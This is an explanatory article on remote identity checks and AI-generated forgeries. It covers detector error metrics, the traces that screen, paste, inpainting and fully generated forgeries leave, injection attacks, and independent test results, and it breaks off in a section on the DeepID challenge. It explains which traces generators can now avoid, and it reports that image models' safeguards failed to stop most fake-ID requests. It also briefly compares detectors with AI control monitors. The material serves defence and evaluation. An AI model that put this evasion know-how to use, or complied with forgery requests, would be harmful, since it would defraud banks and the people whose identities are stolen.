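# AI forgery and automated identity checks: how detectors degrade, and what that implies for monitoring AI models

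## How does an online identity check work, and how are its errors measured?

Financial firms are legally required to establish who their customers are. Both this duty and the checks that fulfil it are called know your customer (KYC). Many firms now run these checks through a phone or a web browser. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software decides whether both are genuine. Governments use similar checks for benefits and border control. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists two usual components: automated validation of a government-issued document, and comparison of a live face with that document.

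Forgers tried to fool such checks long before AI, using printed copies, screens and hand-edited text. They now also have generators, AI models that produce or alter images, video or text. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of forged identity documents, describes a shift from forgeries that took editing skill and knowledge of a document's layout to forgeries that a person can request in ordinary language. Firms respond with detectors, systems that score an input as genuine or forged. A detector's protection depends on where it sits in the process and on how often it passes forgeries or flags genuine inputs.

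### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman opens a bank account from her phone. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a typical workflow, in which the app captures her identity document, reads the document's chip where it can, and takes a selfie for comparison. The chip holds cryptographic proof of origin, which a photograph lacks, but many remote checks don't use it. The *Identity Proofing Overview* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into three stages. Resolution means collecting enough evidence to single out one real person, validation means confirming that the evidence is genuine and its data accurate, and verification means confirming that the applicant is the person the document belongs to.

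She begins by photographing her driving licence. The bank now has only an image, and is trusting that her phone's camera took it a moment ago and that a physical card was in front of the lens. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* therefore oblige providers to capture the document live and to test that a physical card was present.

Next, software validates the document by checking the layout, looking for signs of tampering, and comparing the machine-readable strip or barcode with the printed text. A pass shows that the image resembles a genuine licence in the features the software measures, and the bank has to trust that a forger cannot reproduce them. As Das and colleagues point out, an examiner holding the card can also check ultraviolet ink, raised features and the material itself. A phone photograph leaves considerably fewer features to check and adds blur, uneven light and compression.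 NIST's tolerances are correspondingly loose, allowing an automated document check to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

The bank then looks up her name, date of birth and licence number, either with the authority that issued the licence or with a company whose records trace back to such an authority. A match shows that the records contain a person with these details, but not that she is that person. A thief can copy a victim's details exactly, and the records may contain a synthetic identity, which is an invented person. NIST does not accept correct answers to personal questions as verification.

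Most remote checks therefore use the applicant's face to link her to the paperwork. She takes a selfie, and a liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, a mask or a screen. Some systems ask her to blink or turn her head, while others only analyse the image. Either way, the bank again assumes that the pictures came from the camera.

A separate algorithm compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence. NIST sets much tighter limits for this step, allowing at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and at most one false rejection in 100. A false match occurs when the algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person. The false-match limit is the strictest in the guideline, but it does not stop a forger who puts his own portrait on a licence in someone else's name. Once the forged licence has passed the document check, he will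 pass the face match without any error by the algorithm, because both pictures show him.

Finally, the system combines the results and approves the application, refuses it, or refers it to a person. NIST recommends manual review to catch errors in the automated analysis, and trained "trusted referees" for applicants who fail an automated step. Reviewers can weigh circumstances that software cannot, such as a recent change of name. In a remote check, however, they see only what arrives over the same connection, and NIST considers every type of remote check, including live video sessions with an agent, vulnerable in some way to forged media. If the system refers only doubtful cases, reviewers don't see the forgeries it approves.

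A genuine customer has to pass every step, so rejection rates accumulate. If a document check rejects 10% of honest applicants and a face match rejects 1% of the remainder, together they reject about 11%. Liveness checks and blurred photographs can add to that total. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues recruited 3,991 people in the United States to try five commercial systems on their own devices. The systems wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 53.1% of genuine users. The study included no attacks, so its results don't show whether the system with the most rejections was also the most secure.

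### Where a forgery enters

In a presentation attack, the forger shows a false document or face to a real camera. In an injection attack, the forger feeds false images or video into the system in place of what its camera captured. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), says this replacement happens before the software extracts features from the image. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a talk by the specification's editor, shows the system as a chain from capture device to signal processing to matching to decision. Presentation attacks target the capture device, while injection attacks target the connection between the capture device and the signal processing.

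A presentation attack would happen when the woman with the phone photographs the licence or her face. An injection attack would happen just afterwards, inside the phone or on the way to the bank's server. Forgers can inject documents as well as faces. Das and colleagues count submitting a manipulated document image through an upload page as an injection, because no trusted camera captured the image.

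A fake shown to a camera leaves traces that injected media need not carry. A photograph of a screen tends to show interference patterns, and a photograph of a printout shows the texture of the print. According to Carta, the best liveness systems now detect screens easily, which makes injection attractive to attackers. A good result against presentation attacks is therefore weak evidence about injection. NIST requires remote face checks to accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks, but it ties the test to an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, that covers only attacks at the capture device. NIST says liveness checks give some protection against injection, since an injected video still has to look alive, but that they cannot deal with every case.

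### Thresholds and error rates

A detector usually produces a score, for instance a number from 0 to 1 where higher means more suspicious. The operator chooses a threshold and rejects whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more forgeries and also rejects more honest customers; raising it does the reverse. Five measures describe the result:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the system wrongly accepts as genuine.
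- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly rejects.
- Recall is the share of forgeries that it catches. Over the same set of attacks, recall equals 1 − APCER.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

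Neither APCER nor BPCER means much without the other. In a test by Das and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rejected none of 136 genuine documents at the default threshold, but it also accepted 37% of the forgeries.

A single APCER can also mislead if it averages over different kinds of attack. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard that defines both rates, calculates APCER separately for each "species" of attack, meaning each way of making a forgery. Its example compares two systems against ten species. System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of each species. System 1 has the higher average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth method will get past it every time. ISO/IEC also warn against assuming that error rates for one set of attacks hold for another.

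EER and AUROC are popular because each gives a single number without anyone having to agree on a threshold. For security purposes this is a defect. EER describes only the threshold at which the two error rates are equal, and a bank has no particular reason to operate there. AUROC summarises all thresholds, including ones that would reject nearly every customer. A bank would do better to choose the share of forgeries it can tolerate, say 1%, set the threshold to match, and measure the share of honest people it then rejects. This measure is BPCER at a fixed APCER of 1%. It depends heavily on the few most convincing forgeries, because the bank can catch them only by rejecting the many genuine documents that score the same. Those few forgeries hardly affect EER.

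Another reason to fix APCER at a low value is that forgers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a forger who makes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 18%.

The benchmark by Das and colleagues shows how far the two approaches can diverge. They ran nine publicly available models on the 136 genuine documents and on 560 photographs of 140 cards they had forged with generative editing and printed on plastic. Three of the nine models illustrate the divergence: two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a specialised detector by Chen and colleagues.

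| Model | EER | BPCER at 10% APCER | BPCER at 5% APCER | BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.8% | 26.5% | 32.4% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 42.2% | 59.3% | 73.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 32.3% | 49.3% | 64.7% | 79.4% |

GPT-5's EER is less than half that of the specialised detector. But when the threshold is set so that only 1% of forgeries pass, both reject nearly four in five genuine documents, and GPT-5's advantage nearly disappears. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects slightly fewer than GPT-5 at that setting, but the difference is about seven documents out of 136, too small to rank the two. The exact percentages are unreliable because the 1% threshold depends on only five or six of the 560 attack images. However, all nine models rejected at least 70% of genuine documents at that threshold, which EER alone would not have shown.

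### What a 5% error rate means for 100,000 applicants

APCER and BPCER are percentages of two groups that differ greatly in size. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts, 1% of them are forgers, and both error rates are 5%. The system catches 950 of the 1,000 forgers and lets 50 through. It also rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine applicants. Only about 16% of the 5,900 people it rejects are forgers.

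In general, if *p* is the share of forgers among applicants, the share of rejections that are correct is

*p* × recall ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × BPCER).

With forgers this rare, most rejections are false alarms. Raising recall from 95% to 99% increases the share of rejections that are correct only from 16% to 17%. Cutting BPCER from 5% to 0.5%, with recall unchanged, raises that share to 66%. If only one applicant in 1,000 is a forger, fewer than 2% of the original system's rejections are correct.

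The check is still useful. One applicant in 100 is a forger, compared with about one in 1,900 of the 94,100 whom the bank accepts. The difficulty is in reviewing the rejections. A reviewer who cleared all 5,900 without looking at them would be right 84% of the time, but would let in every forger the software had caught.

The bank also can't simply demand a stricter setting. If it used a detector with GPT-5's measured rates and set the threshold so that 1% of forgeries pass, 10 forgers would get through instead of 50, but the bank would turn away about 77,000 of its 99,000 honest applicants.

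All these calculations assume that the forgeries a bank receives resemble the ones in the test, so the error rates may change when forgers' tools change. This also matters for AI control, the safeguards meant to prevent harm from an AI model even if the model works against its overseers. In AI control, a monitor, often a weaker AI model, checks another model's outputs or actions for harm. Like an identity check, the monitor has a threshold and can miss harm or raise false alarms.

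## What traces do forgeries leave, and which can generators now avoid?

A detector can reject a forgery only if making it left a measurable trace in the image the bank receives. This trace might be a pattern from a printer or screen, an irregularity in the pixels, or a mistake such as a wrong font. Das and colleagues sort forged documents into four classes by the skill and tools they require: opportunistic, structure-preserving, AI-assisted and fully generated. The same alteration can fall into several classes. To change a date of birth, a forger could type over the old one, paste digits from another genuine licence, or have a generator redraw the line, and each method leaves different evidence.

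### Screens, printouts and typed-over text

Opportunistic forgeries require little knowledge of the document and no special tools. The forger shows the camera a printed or on-screen copy of a licence, or types over a field in basic editing software.

Moiré is the interference pattern of wavy bands in photographs of screens. The screen and the camera's sensor are both fine grids, and where they almost line up, the small mismatch between them repeats across the picture as much wider stripes. The texture in photographs of printouts is halftone, the tiny dots that ordinary printers use to make intermediate shades. Issuers print genuine cards too, but mostly by methods that leave other textures.

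Moiré and halftone patterns repeat at regular intervals, so detectors often look for them with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. A regular pattern adds sharp peaks at a few of those widths. In one system that Das and colleagues describe, a neural network first separates out digitally edited images, and a second network then uses the Fourier transform to sort the remaining images into real, printed and screen-displayed documents. Detectors of this kind classify the image as a whole and don't show which part is suspicious.

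Typed-over text usually contains errors that a careful person could see, such as letters of the wrong weight, uneven spacing or a break in the background. The oldest automated detectors use hand-coded rules to find these errors. They draw a box around each character and compare heights, angles and thicknesses, or they measure alignment and line spacing. This works because genuine documents of one type hardly vary, but it fails once the forger gets the font right.

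### Pieces copied from genuine documents

The easiest way to get the font right is to copy the letters from a real document. In a structure-preserving forgery, the forger copies a portrait, a signature or a text field from one document into another of the same type. Every letter is authentic and in the right place, so font and layout checks detect little.

A piece pasted in from another photograph can leave traces where it meets the rest of the picture. It may have a hard edge, be lit from a different direction, or carry different noise. Every camera adds a faint pattern of noise to its pictures, partly from hardware imperfections and partly from the processing that turns the sensor's signal into an image, so the pasted piece brings another pattern with it. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a detector called TruFor uses this. One network extracts the noise,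 and a second compares it with the visible picture. TruFor then outputs a map of the regions that don't fit and a score for the whole image. Other detectors in this family feed the network a map of the picture's edges so that it gives more weight to unnatural boundaries.

A forger can print the altered document and show the print to a camera. According to Das and colleagues, printing and recapture can leave traces that expose the forgery, but they can also mask the weaker traces of the join.

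### Fields that a generator redraws

Pasting leaves a seam because the forger moves pixels into surroundings they weren't made for. In an AI-assisted forgery, a generator redraws one part of a genuine image, such as the face or the expiry date, and creates new letters and background to match the rest. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Natural Images* that this can remove the sharp boundaries and local irregularities in fine detail that tampering detectors rely on.

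Forgeries still leave some evidence, as the FantasyID dataset shows. Korshunov and colleagues designed 362 cards for fictional people, printed them on plastic, and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. They then replaced faces or text in the resulting images. Almost all of each forged image has therefore been printed and then photographed or scanned, but the new face or text has not. A detector has to find that difference, though the altered area may be only a small fraction of the card.

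Detectors that judge the whole image can easily miss an edit to one part of a document. UniFD, which Korshunov and colleagues tested, is meant to recognise fully synthetic pictures. It first shrinks the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, which leaves a line of text on a licence only a few pixels high. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore crops out the face and the text fields, scores each separately, and uses the most suspicious field's score for the whole document. On FantasyID cards, this gave an AUROC of 0.83 for altered faces and 0.93 for altered text, while a detector given whole documents did no better than chance.

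The comparison is not quite fair, because Kumar and colleagues trained the whole-document detector from scratch on a small set of cards, while the field detectors started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. But when the fields were marked by hand instead of by software, the AUROC for text rose to 0.998. So the text did carry a detectable trace of forgery, and much of the difficulty was in locating the fields precisely.

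The strength of the trace depends on the tool that made the edit. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of text edit. The 2025 DeepID challenge, a competition for detectors of injected documents, also tested entries from 26 teams on small text fields that a specially adapted generator had redrawn and blended into the card. Das and colleagues report that no entry generalised to these fields.

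### Documents with no genuine original

Detectors that look for seams or mismatched noise compare the forged parts of an image with the authentic parts. A fully generated document contains no genuine photograph, so these detectors have no authentic part to compare against.

Other detectors look for traces left by the generator. Many generators enlarge a compact internal representation into the final picture, which can leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. Some detectors measure these relationships, and others look for unusual frequencies. Still others pass the image through a generator and measure how much it changes, on the theory that generators reproduce generated pictures more accurately than real ones. All these traces depend on how a particular generator works, which is one reason accuracy can fall when forgers switch to a new generator.

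Documents are also harder for these detectors, which researchers have mostly trained on everyday photographs. Fu and colleagues ran 545 photographs of books, receipts, tickets and other documents through the same generators as 545 photographs of ordinary scenes. They scored 25 crops of each image from 0 to 1, with higher scores being more suspicious. The highest-scoring crop averaged 0.24 above the central crop for ordinary scenes and 0.33 above it for documents. Many detectors examine only the centre, so they can miss the part of the image that reveals the forgery.

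Generated crops were easier to detect when they contained text. With the threshold set to pass 95% of genuine images, one detector caught 43% of generated crops without text and 53% of those with a moderate amount. Fu and colleagues suggest that the edges of letters have much more fine detail than blank paper, and so more places where errors could appear. They did not test identity cards, where the difference may be smaller because few areas are blank.

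A generated document can also contain inconsistencies, such as a date of birth that doesn't match the machine-readable strip or a field where the issuing country never puts one. Das and colleagues argue that detection has to shift towards checking layout and meaning, because these checks don't depend on how the image reached the bank. General-purpose AI models that handle both images and text are fairly good at this. In a study that the survey covers, GPT-4o beat open-source models at spotting altered text, partly by detecting inconsistent fonts and logical contradictions. However, these checks can't catch a forgery if the forger supplies consistent details and the generator draws them correctly.

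A different approach is to compare submissions with each other, since forgeries from the same workshop tend to be similar. Das and colleagues describe a system that grouped 20,448 Canadian identity documents by similarity and found 276 frauds, including 222 that existing detectors had missed. These were physical forgeries. It is uncertain whether generated documents cluster as clearly, because a generator can easily vary its output.

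Du, Zhu and colleagues, in *ForensicHub*, divide research on forgery into four separate fields, which cover deepfakes, manipulated images, AI-generated images and manipulated documents. A single forged licence may fall under all four. Forgeries that are harder to detect no longer necessarily take more skill to make. Das and colleagues rate fully generated documents as the hardest class to detect, yet they rate the skill required as low to moderate, below that for AI-assisted editing.

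### Why injected forgeries carry less evidence

When a forger prints a generated licence on plastic and shows it to a phone camera, the printer's dots, the card's reflections and the camera's noise can reveal the forgery even if the image itself is perfect. Injecting the image file directly into the identity check skips the printing and filming that produce these traces.

An injected image can still contain traces of editing. Das and colleagues list differences in noise between authentic and synthetic regions, blurred boundaries, breaks in compression, and irregular text. Breaks in compression arise because common image formats discard detail block by block, and an edited region may have been compressed a different number of times from its surroundings. Most of these clues again depend on comparing the edited region with a genuine one. If an injected document is fully generated, a detector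 can use only the generator's statistical traces and any mistakes in the content.

Apps and servers also resize and recompress honest customers' photographs, which alters the faint noise left by the camera. A bank that treated the absence of this noise as suspicious could therefore flag genuine photographs.

### Faces

Selfies pose similar problems, and the best-known clue, infrequent blinking, has already lost much of its value. People in early deepfake videos often hardly blinked, probably because the generators' training photographs seldom showed closed eyes, so a detector could count blinks. Generators trained on video learn to reproduce blinking, and in a live face swap the forger's blinks can carry over to the borrowed face. In that case, a liveness check that requires a blink shows that someone is present without establishing whose face it is.

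Face swaps also have a boundary, because the software generates only the inner part of the face and merges it with the forger's or the victim's own hair, ears and neck. Skin tone, sharpness or noise may change along this boundary, but face-swapping tools routinely smooth it. Das and colleagues say this is why ready-made tampering detectors did little better than chance on swapped portraits in the DeepID challenge. Kumar and colleagues also found altered faces harder to detect than altered text, probably because software can compare a letter with its correct shape but has no such reference for a stranger's face.

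A face generated from scratch has no boundary. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) lists unnaturally smooth skin, excessive symmetry and inconsistent lighting as typical signs of a generated face, but adds that these expose fakes of low or medium quality, and that the best fakes are now nearly indistinguishable from real faces.

Morphing blends the portraits of two people into one. The result can resemble both well enough for either to pass the face match, so the matching algorithm does not protect against it.

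Video provides evidence that a single selfie lacks, because consecutive frames have to be consistent. The edge of a swapped face may flicker, skin texture may jump, or the nose and ears may not move in proportion as the head turns. Das and colleagues list consistency between frames, motion and depth as cues for detecting injection in video. They also note that video compression creates irregularities within and between frames, so an honest customer's video may show some of the same signs on a slow connection.

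### How good are generated documents?

Two investigations from 2026 seem to disagree about how well generators can forge identity documents. Vinogradov concluded in January that they imitate the surface of a document but not its forensic structure. In June, the detection company AI or Not announced that 92% of its attempts to obtain a fake government ID from commercial image generators succeeded.

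Vinogradov asked publicly available generators to create documents from nothing, place a flat template in a realistic scene, replace portraits, and add text, then inspected the results as a document examiner would. The overall layout and colours were often plausible, but the details of manufacture were not. Where a real card has a laser-engraved portrait, the generators produced something like a greyscale digital photograph with artificial grain. Portraits meant to look inkjet-printed had no dots. Generators also damaged parts they should have left alone, flattening the security pattern around a new portrait and turning microtext (lettering too small to read without magnification) into meaningless marks.

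This is one expert's qualitative judgement. Vinogradov calls his examples illustrative, ran no automated identity check on the images, and used models that newer ones have since surpassed. He says the main limit on his conclusion is that blur, compression and poor light hide the details that gave the forgeries away. A bank that accepts a mediocre phone photograph may therefore be unable to tell whether a portrait is engraved.

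According to AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026), the company made 75 attempts to generate IDs with 16 models, and 69 of them (92%) returned an ID "of some quality". That includes images with wrong fonts, garbled microprint and badly proportioned seals. Only five models produced documents that the company graded as high-fidelity, meaning plausible and without noticeable defects. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* blurs this distinction by presenting the 92% as a success rate for fakes that looked authentic to human reviewers.

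So the 92% mostly measures how often a model's safeguards failed to stop a request. The high-fidelity grade measures how a document looks to a person. Neither shows whether a forgery would pass an identity check, and AI or Not says it did not test machine-readable zone checks, chip reads, database lookups or liveness checks. Its detector flagged every generated ID, but the company sells that detector and ran the test itself.

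The two findings are therefore compatible. A document can look right to a reviewer and still lack engraving, and in principle it can also contain statistical traces no human would notice. But Vinogradov regards unmodified generators as a limited threat where checks examine material and texture, while AI or Not treats convincing forgeries as available to anyone who can type a request. Which view fits a particular bank depends on the quality of the photographs it accepts and what it checks them for.

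Forgers also don't have to use a generator for everything. Vinogradov examined what was publicly known about two commercial forgery services and concluded that they probably relied mainly on templates of real documents and conventional editing, and made little use of generative AI. Tests of generators alone may therefore underestimate what forgers can do with them.

### Do generators still fail at non-Latin scripts?

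Das and colleagues found that multimodal generators often malform Chinese and Bengali characters on identity cards, a flaw that a phone photograph would not necessarily hide. In 200 attempts to fill in text fields across three scripts, the generators formed the characters correctly in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. In one example, the generator replaced a four-character Chinese name with other characters. Long or complex names caused the most trouble.

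Bengali is difficult to render because consonants merge into joined forms and vowels attach to them as extra marks, so a generator trained on little Bengali has many combinations to get wrong. Software built for the script can detect these errors by testing whether each character exists and whether its strokes and spacing are right. However, Das and colleagues report one figure per script, not one per model, and text rendering has improved quickly.

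For Chinese, the best commercial models have since closed the gap. *UltraText Bench* (October 2026) tested 24 model configurations on generating images with long passages of exact text, in settings including forms, certificates and invoices. Another AI model scored the results from 0 to 100, mainly for accuracy, completeness and legibility. The table gives the scores of six generators at the hardest of three levels.

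| Generator | Availability | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | Commercial | 77 | 18 |
| GPT Image 2 | Commercial | 99 | 99 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Commercial | 97 | 97 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | Open-weight | 58 | 83 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Open-weight | 43 | 50 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | Open-weight | 36 | 12 |

OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, released in December 2025, scored 18 on dense Chinese text, and within a year its successor scored a near-perfect 99. The scores are a judging model's ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and that model gave full marks to at least one image with degraded small print. The English prompts at this level were also about three times as long as the Chinese ones, so the English and Chinese scores are not strictly comparable. Neither problem could plausibly explain such a large rise. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remain much less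 reliable, so malformed Chinese characters may still expose forgeries made with them.

There is less evidence on Bengali. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) comes closer to the forger's task, since it tests changes to text in an existing image. It used 300 posters, each in 12 languages, and gave 12 model configurations the same editing instructions for each version. Averaged across the configurations, Bengali had the third-largest drop in score from English, after Hebrew and Arabic. But that average includes several old and weak models. Nano Banana 2 scored 4.10 out of 5 in English and averaged 4.00 in the other eleven languages, while GPT Image 1.5 fell from 4.05 to 3.53. Nano Banana 2 could still be clearly worse at Bengali than at the rest, because Bengali counts for only an eleventh of its non-English average.

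OpenAI also reports "significant gains" in several non-Latin scripts, including Bengali and Hindi, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026), but the quoted statement includes no measurement. Neither benchmark used identity cards, where small type, fixed field widths and patterned backgrounds leave less room for error than a poster does. A bank that checks Bengali documents could still test for malformed characters, but it should not count on the 6% that Das and colleagues measured.

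## How well do identity checks perform in independent tests?

Companies that sell identity checks publish accuracy figures, but each chooses its own forgeries and threshold, so the figures are hard to compare. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested many companies' systems on the same documents and faces at the Maryland Test Facility. Its latest programme, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tested face matching, document checks and liveness checks separately. DHS published the results in 2026, with code names in place of company names. Several companies have since identified themselves, but the worst performers remain anonymous.

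### Document checks

DHS set a threshold for each error rate and a stricter goal. According to Microblink (2026), one of the companies that took part, the threshold was 10% both for accepting fakes and for rejecting genuine IDs. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven document systems missed the threshold for fakes and four missed it for genuine IDs. Only one system met both. Figures are public for four of the seven:

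| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine IDs rejected | Processing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 0.88% | 3.15% | 0% |
| 5 (Incode) | 13.79% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 3 | just under 5.7% | over 10% | over 10% |
| 4 | over 10% | over 97% | under 10% |

System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine IDs and more than 10% of fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass. This is worse than chance, since a system that accepted cards at random would accept the same share of each, and a badly chosen threshold cannot explain it. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Microblink has a commercial interest in that finding, but it is true of system 4.

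Incode's system hardly ever rejected a genuine customer, but it accepted about one fake in seven. If attempts are independent, a forger with five different fakes would have a 52% chance of getting at least one past it, compared with 4% for Microblink's system. Part of that difference may come from the companies' choice of thresholds. One pair of error rates per system is not enough to tell how many more fakes Incode's system could have caught with a stricter threshold, which would also have rejected more genuine customers.

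Incode said in a blog post that its document check had identified fakes "at the rates required by the program goals", but Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports the 13.79% figure, which missed even the looser threshold. Incode's post also says the document track tested liveness and resistance to injection. Biometric Update, Microblink and another Incode post all describe the track as a test of document authenticity, so its results are weak evidence about resistance to injection.

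Accounts also differ on which IDs DHS used. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink reports more than 2,000 genuine IDs from 23 states and Washington DC. Most likely, Maryland and California were where DHS recruited volunteers. Incode says that the face-matching track had volunteers in those two states and IDs from several states. The fakes came through a DHS forensic laboratory, and the test used photographs of them taken with several phone models. Neither Biometric Update nor Microblink says how many of the fakes involved generative AI.

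DHS had earlier run a similar programme, whose 2024 results covered 12 document systems tested on 1,000 genuine state IDs and 1,000 fakes. DHS never released the detailed document results, so outsiders can't tell whether document checks have improved. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, accuracy depended on the issuing state and the phone, and DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. NIST later adopted that limit, which most systems in the 2025 test still failed to meet.

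### Liveness checks

DHS tested six active liveness systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight passive systems met the threshold for the share of genuine users rejected (BPCER), but only one met the threshold for the share of attacks accepted (APCER). That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Most of the other vendors had probably tuned their systems to avoid annoying customers, although the attacks may also have been unusually difficult.

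Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold. One of them, from Identy.io, let no attack through but rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia Public Security, met every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%. Its average transaction took 23 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds of processing for Paravision's passive system.

A system with an APCER of zero may still be beatable. A system that stops 300 out of 300 independent attacks could still have a true error rate of about 1%. The test also covered only three classes of attack, according to Identy.io's chief executive.

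In the 2024 results, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Products already varied very widely: the median system accepted 2% of the attacks that used screens and printouts, while the worst accepted 88%. These results don't show that liveness checks have since become worse, because the vendors and attacks may have changed. Active systems made errors with 20% of users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

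Lighting and the choice of phone can change these error rates considerably. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 paid volunteers. The vendors had configured their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems kept that rate below 3% on all three phone models. Four did when volunteers took their own selfies through an automated app, and only one did in dim light.

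One system rejected almost nobody in office lighting. In dim light it rejected 66% of volunteers on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Howard and colleagues estimate that, averaged over systems and phones, dim light roughly quadruples the odds of a wrong rejection and automated capture doubles them. They tested no attacks, so the effect of these conditions on security is unknown. But a bank that received many complaints about wrong rejections might well loosen its threshold, which would let more attacks through.

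### Face matching

Face matching did much better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the DHS thresholds and five met all the goals. Paravision's system wrongly accepted fewer than 0.01% of strangers and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.08% of genuine users. But three systems rejected more than half of genuine users. Some systems had trouble finding and cropping the portrait on the ID, a step that accounted for 55% of all errors in the 2024 results.

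Most false-match rates come from comparing random pairs of strangers, but a forger can choose a victim who resembles him. When DHS compared people with similar demographic characteristics, the median system's false-match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it acceptably low. In the 2024 results, demographically matched impostors succeeded 10 times as often as random ones, though the better systems still stopped nearly all of them. The company Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 matched comparisons, or one in 5,000.

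However, the bank still depends on its document check to catch a forger who has put his own portrait on a licence, and document checks performed much worse in the same programme.

### Do competition winners do better?

Academic competitions can test more entries than DHS does, and they usually show how error rates change with the threshold. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 74 models on 23,851 images of ID cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The forgeries were printouts, screen displays and composites, with no injection attacks. Teams in one track trained on a shared dataset of 12,000 images of mock-up cards, while those in the other could use any data, including private collections of real documents. The organisers also entered their own models for comparison.

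| Model | Training data | EER | BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode, winner of the open track | Chosen by the company | 6.4% | 23.0% |
| Organisers' model 1 | Private genuine documents, private attacks | 6.1% | 23.6% |
| Organisers' model 2 | Private genuine documents, public attacks | 7.1% | 22.7% |
| Dragons, winner of the shared-data track | Shared mock-ups | 11.3% | 61.0% |

At 1% APCER, Incode's entry rejected 23.0% of genuine documents, a large improvement on the 90.7% rejected by the previous year's best entry on the same test images. But a bank using Incode's system at that setting would still turn away nearly one in four honest applicants.

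Results from the organisers' two models suggest that researchers particularly lack images of genuine documents. Both models were trained on the same 64,933 images of genuine cards, and replacing the private attack images with public ones barely changed the result. This may not hold for generated forgeries, because the test contained familiar kinds of attack. The organisers' private documents may also have resembled the test images more closely than other teams' data did. Das and colleagues describe a study that similarly found that, for unfamiliar documents, the quality of genuine images mattered more than the number of attack samples.

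The 2026 edition of the competition added passports. Each entry's score, where lower is better, is a weighted average of the share of genuine documents it wrongly rejects (BPCER) when the share of attacks it wrongly accepts (APCER) is 10%, 5% and 1%, with half the weight on the 1% setting. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incode won both tracks, scoring 27.8% in the shared-data track and 68.7% in the open track. The winning scores in 2025 were 40.5% and 14.8%, respectively.

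The open track's winning error score was more than four times as high as a year earlier, although *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents*, published by competition co-organiser Facephi, says error rates have fallen in both tracks since the first edition. The later test included passports, so the two years are not directly comparable and the increase does not show that the technology has declined. But Incode won the open track both times, and its low score in 2025 evidently did not carry over to the broader set of documents. Facephi says no universal system yet handles documents from any country with a low error rate.

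### Injected forgeries in the DeepID challenge

The 2025 DeepID challenge covered injected documents instead (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*). Its 26 teams trained detectors using FantasyID, the dataset of fictional cards. The organisers then tested the entries on other FantasyID images and on a private collection of 20,000 images of real identity documents, both genuine and altered. They ranked the entries by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses items or flags the wrong ones.

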